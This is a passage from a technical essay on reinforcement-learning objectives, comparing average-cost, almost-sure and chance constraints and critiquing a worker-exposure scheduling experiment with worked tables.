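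A designer who uses a standard fairness measure still has to decide whether to measure fairness within a shift or over many. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* recommends Lorenz dominance, which it applies to average returns. To apply it, the designer sorts the groups' results from lowest to highest and replaces each with the sum of all results up to and including it. One policy dominates another if its list of sums is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. The taxi lottery over (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which becomes (5, 10), while the certain (4, 4) becomes (4, 8), so the lottery dominates. When the measure is applied to single shifts, both outcomes of the lottery become (0, 10), and neither option dominates.

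### Limits on the average and limits on every run

The same choice arises when a designer limits a quantity such as energy use, damage or exposure to a chemical. Suppose the limit is 1, and under a given policy the quantity is 0 in 90% of runs and 10 in the other 10%. The average is 1, so the policy meets a limit on the average, but it breaks a limit on individual runs in 10% of them.

Mutti and colleagues list linear constraints among the goals that do not depend on the number of trials. This is correct for limits on the average, because their proof uses the constraint λ·d^π ≤ c for any number of trials. A limit on every run instead requires λ·d_1 ≤ c with probability one, which rules out many more policies.

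To include the limit in the utility, let F(d) be r·d if λ·d ≤ c, and minus infinity otherwise. The number of trials then matters because F is concave but not linear, even though the reward and the cost are both linear. For the policy above, F(d^π) is the ordinary average reward, while E[F(d_1)] is minus infinity.

If the limit applies to the average cost of n actual runs, averaging over more runs helps only when the policy keeps its expected cost below the limit. The table shows how often the average cost of n independent runs exceeds a limit of 1 when a bad run costs 10 and has a probability of 10% or 8%.

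| Runs pooled | Bad run in 10% of cases | Bad run in 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 19% |
| 100 | 42% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 1% |

As the number of runs grows, if the expected cost is exactly at the limit, violations become smaller but more frequent, and their frequency approaches one half. If the expected cost is 0.8, the risk of a violation eventually disappears, but at ten or a hundred runs it is still higher than for a single run. An optimiser with a limit on the average usually brings the expected cost up to the limit, because leaving a margin reduces the reward.

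A limit that holds with probability one is called an almost-sure constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as a separate problem from the usual limit on expected cost. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) motivate it with the example of an aircraft, for which a policy that lands safely 99% of the time may not be good enough.

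Their method adds the remaining cost budget to the state. Without discounting, the budget starts at the limit and falls by the cost of each step. As long as costs are never negative, a budget that falls below zero stays there, so a negative budget always means a violation. The method then replaces the ordinary objective with a very bad score at every step where the budget is negative. This gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem on a larger state, much like adding the accrued return to the state for ESR. The guarantee is exact in theory, where the bad score is infinite, but in practice the score is finite, so the best policy may carry a small risk of a violation if the reward is high enough.

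The budget matters because the right action depends on how much of it the agent has already used. In a ten-step example from *SCPO* (2023) with a limit of 5, the agent has to switch actions once it reaches the limit, but the original state doesn't show when that happens. A clock would be enough if every run used the budget at the same rate. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state in a double-pendulum task, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. Removing it did little harm in a single-pendulum task, because all runs started from nearly the same position and had similar budgets left at any given time.

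*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also keeps track of the accumulated cost. It subtracts λ times the total cost from the reward of every run that exceeds the limit, and nothing from other runs. The Lagrangian method, a common method for limits on the average, subtracts λ times the total cost from the reward of every run. For the policy that costs 0 or 10, both methods subtract λ on average. For a policy that costs exactly 1 every time, the Lagrangian method still subtracts λ but the 2023 method subtracts nothing, so only the 2023 method's penalty distinguishes the two policies.

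Experiments by Sootla and colleagues show how a policy can be safe on average but unsafe in particular runs. In the double-pendulum task, the methods that limited average cost kept costs low from some starting positions but incurred high costs from others. Their own method stayed within the limit in the pendulum tests. In a harder navigation task, a few of its runs broke the limit, while the average-cost methods broke it regularly. The tests used 100 runs for most policies, which is too few to establish that a policy stays within the limit with probability one. A policy that breaks the limit in 3% of runs would show no violations in 100 runs about one time in twenty.

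The remaining budget is also useful for limits on the average. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses it as an extra state for both kinds of limit. A constraint is almost sure if the final budget must be non-negative in every run, rather than on average.

Some limits have to hold at every moment. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits McMahan and Zhu (2024) with planning and learning algorithms for these "anytime" constraints, as well as hardness results. Limiting the running total at every moment is the same as limiting the final total if costs are never negative, but not if the agent can recover costs. For example, a drone that recharges before the end of its flight may have enough energy in total but still run out halfway.

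An almost-sure constraint can be too strict, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. If a cost includes normally distributed noise, it has no upper bound, so no policy can guarantee that it stays under a limit. The designer can then set a chance constraint, which allows violations in a small share of runs. The policy that costs 0 or 10 satisfies a chance constraint of 10% but not one of 5%. A chance constraint combines scoring each run with averaging over runs, because it scores each run as a violation or not and limits the average score. The rule in Space Traders that 88% of trips must succeed has this form, and it cannot apply to a single trip because that trip either succeeds or fails.

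When good runs can't make up for a bad one, the designer has to limit the risk in each run, even if random policies are forbidden. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* advises against random policies for a reservoir, because a policy with some chance of opening the gates could flood a nearby town. But rainfall is random too, so a deterministic policy can also flood the town in some years, and the years without a flood don't make up for that.

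### Harm on several timescales

In August 2026, Mertens and colleagues simulated their example of three workers and three toxic tasks to see how the objectives differ when harm acts on several timescales. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus random noise.

The utility is the sum of three S-shaped curves, one for each worker. Each curve is close to 1 well below a harmful level and close to 0 well above it. The harmful level is 25 for the daily doses in RSR and 400 for the monthly totals in ESR and SER. A fourth objective multiplied the three scores. Mertens and colleagues trained with three random seeds and compared the doses over 50 simulated months.

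| Objective | Algorithm | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | SFDQN, based on deep Q-learning | Workers mostly stay on the task that suits their skill |
| ESR | EUPG | Workers rotate, with all three monthly totals near 400 and some daily doses above 25 |
| SER | NLPPO | The two experienced workers rotate and stay below 400, and the least experienced worker goes far above it |
| All three combined | MONES, an evolutionary search | The least experienced worker does the most toxic task even more often than under SER |

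(The paper later describes the RSR policy as one that switches, which contradicts its own results. The utility function fits the version in the table, because matching tasks to skills keeps every average daily dose below 25.)

Mertens and colleagues attribute these differences to the objectives. But each objective had its own algorithm, so the experiment can't separate the objective's effect from the algorithm's. As a check, the table below uses their published utility functions to score three fixed schedules, ignoring noise. On each day, the more experienced of the two remaining workers does the task of middle toxicity. The combined score is the daily score multiplied twice by the monthly score, because ESR and SER agree when every month is the same.

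| Who does the most toxic task | Monthly doses, most to least experienced | Daily score | Monthly score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most experienced worker, every day | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Least experienced worker, every day | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |
| Shared, for 20, 7 and 3 days | 413, 408, 384 | 2.69 | 1.48 | 5.9 |

The monthly score is highest under both ESR and SER when the least experienced worker always does the most toxic task. The balanced policy that EUPG learned is therefore far from optimal for ESR, and the experiment's contrast between the two criteria comes mainly from the algorithms. The combined objective is higher when the most experienced worker does the task, so the evolutionary search also missed a better policy. Noise changes these scores somewhat but doesn't change their order.

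One worker suffers because the utility curve is nearly flat far above the harmful level, so an extra dose to a worker already there barely lowers the score. Three workers slightly above 400 score about 0.5 each, while two safe workers and one badly poisoned worker score almost 2 in total. A designer who wants to protect everyone should change the utility function, for example to the lowest of the three workers' scores. The shared schedule then scores 0.44, and the other two schedules score 0.08 and 0.

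Mertens and colleagues are right that the employer needs more workers or better protection. Dividing each worker's dose by one minus that worker's skill gives back the toxicity of the task, and the three toxicities always add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If all three workers received the same monthly dose M, then

M × (1/0.25 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.8) = 3,150,

so M ≈ 406. Any schedule that gives one worker less must give another more, so at least one worker always reaches 406.

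So the experiment is poor evidence about the criteria, but the argument that harm can act over different periods does not depend on it. Mertens and colleagues mention two other cases. A company may care about its average time to complete an order, which affects costs, and also about the few very long waits, which lead to bad reviews. In radiotherapy, each session must spare the surrounding organs, while the total dose over all sessions must be enough to kill the tumour.

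They left out exposure over about three months, which they place between ESR and SER. This is the n-trial objective with n = 3, where the utility applies to the average of three monthly totals. Because the months are consecutive and involve the same workers, the employer can give lighter tasks to someone who had a bad month. The policy then needs a memory that lasts from one month to the next, as with other sequential trials.

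But calendar months may be the wrong unit. Suppose a worker receives 20 a day in the second half of one month and the first half of the next, and 6 a day otherwise. Each month's total is 390, below the harmful level, but the total for the 30 days in the middle is 600. To limit the dose over any 30 days, the agent needs a record of recent daily doses, because a running total that restarts each month would not include all 30 of those days.

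Existing objectives can express some goals with several timescales. Daily and monthly harm both belong to a single run, so the designer can add them into one score for that run and use ESR. If long-term average exposure also matters, the two-layer formula of Kim and colleagues can include all three. The inner function records each run's daily harm, monthly harm and total dose, and the outer function combines their averages over runs. However, their algorithm requires a concave outer function, and an S-shaped curve is not concave. The formula can therefore express the goal in this example, but there is no reliable algorithm for it.

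The table below matches common features of a goal to a formulation. A goal with several of these features may need a combination.

| Feature of the goal | Formulation |
|---|---|
| The utility is linear, and any limit applies to the average | Ordinary reward, with an expected-cost constraint if needed |
| Harm or benefit depends on a single step | Utility applied at every step (RSR) |
| One run cannot make up for another | Single-trial objective (ESR) |
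| A few runs make up for each other | n-trial objective |
| Many nearly independent runs make up for each other | Expected-occupancy objective (SER) |
| Many runs make up for each other but share the same luck | n-trial objective, with the shared luck in the model |
| No run may exceed a limit | Almost-sure constraint, with the remaining budget in the state |
| A small share of runs may exceed a limit | Chance constraint |
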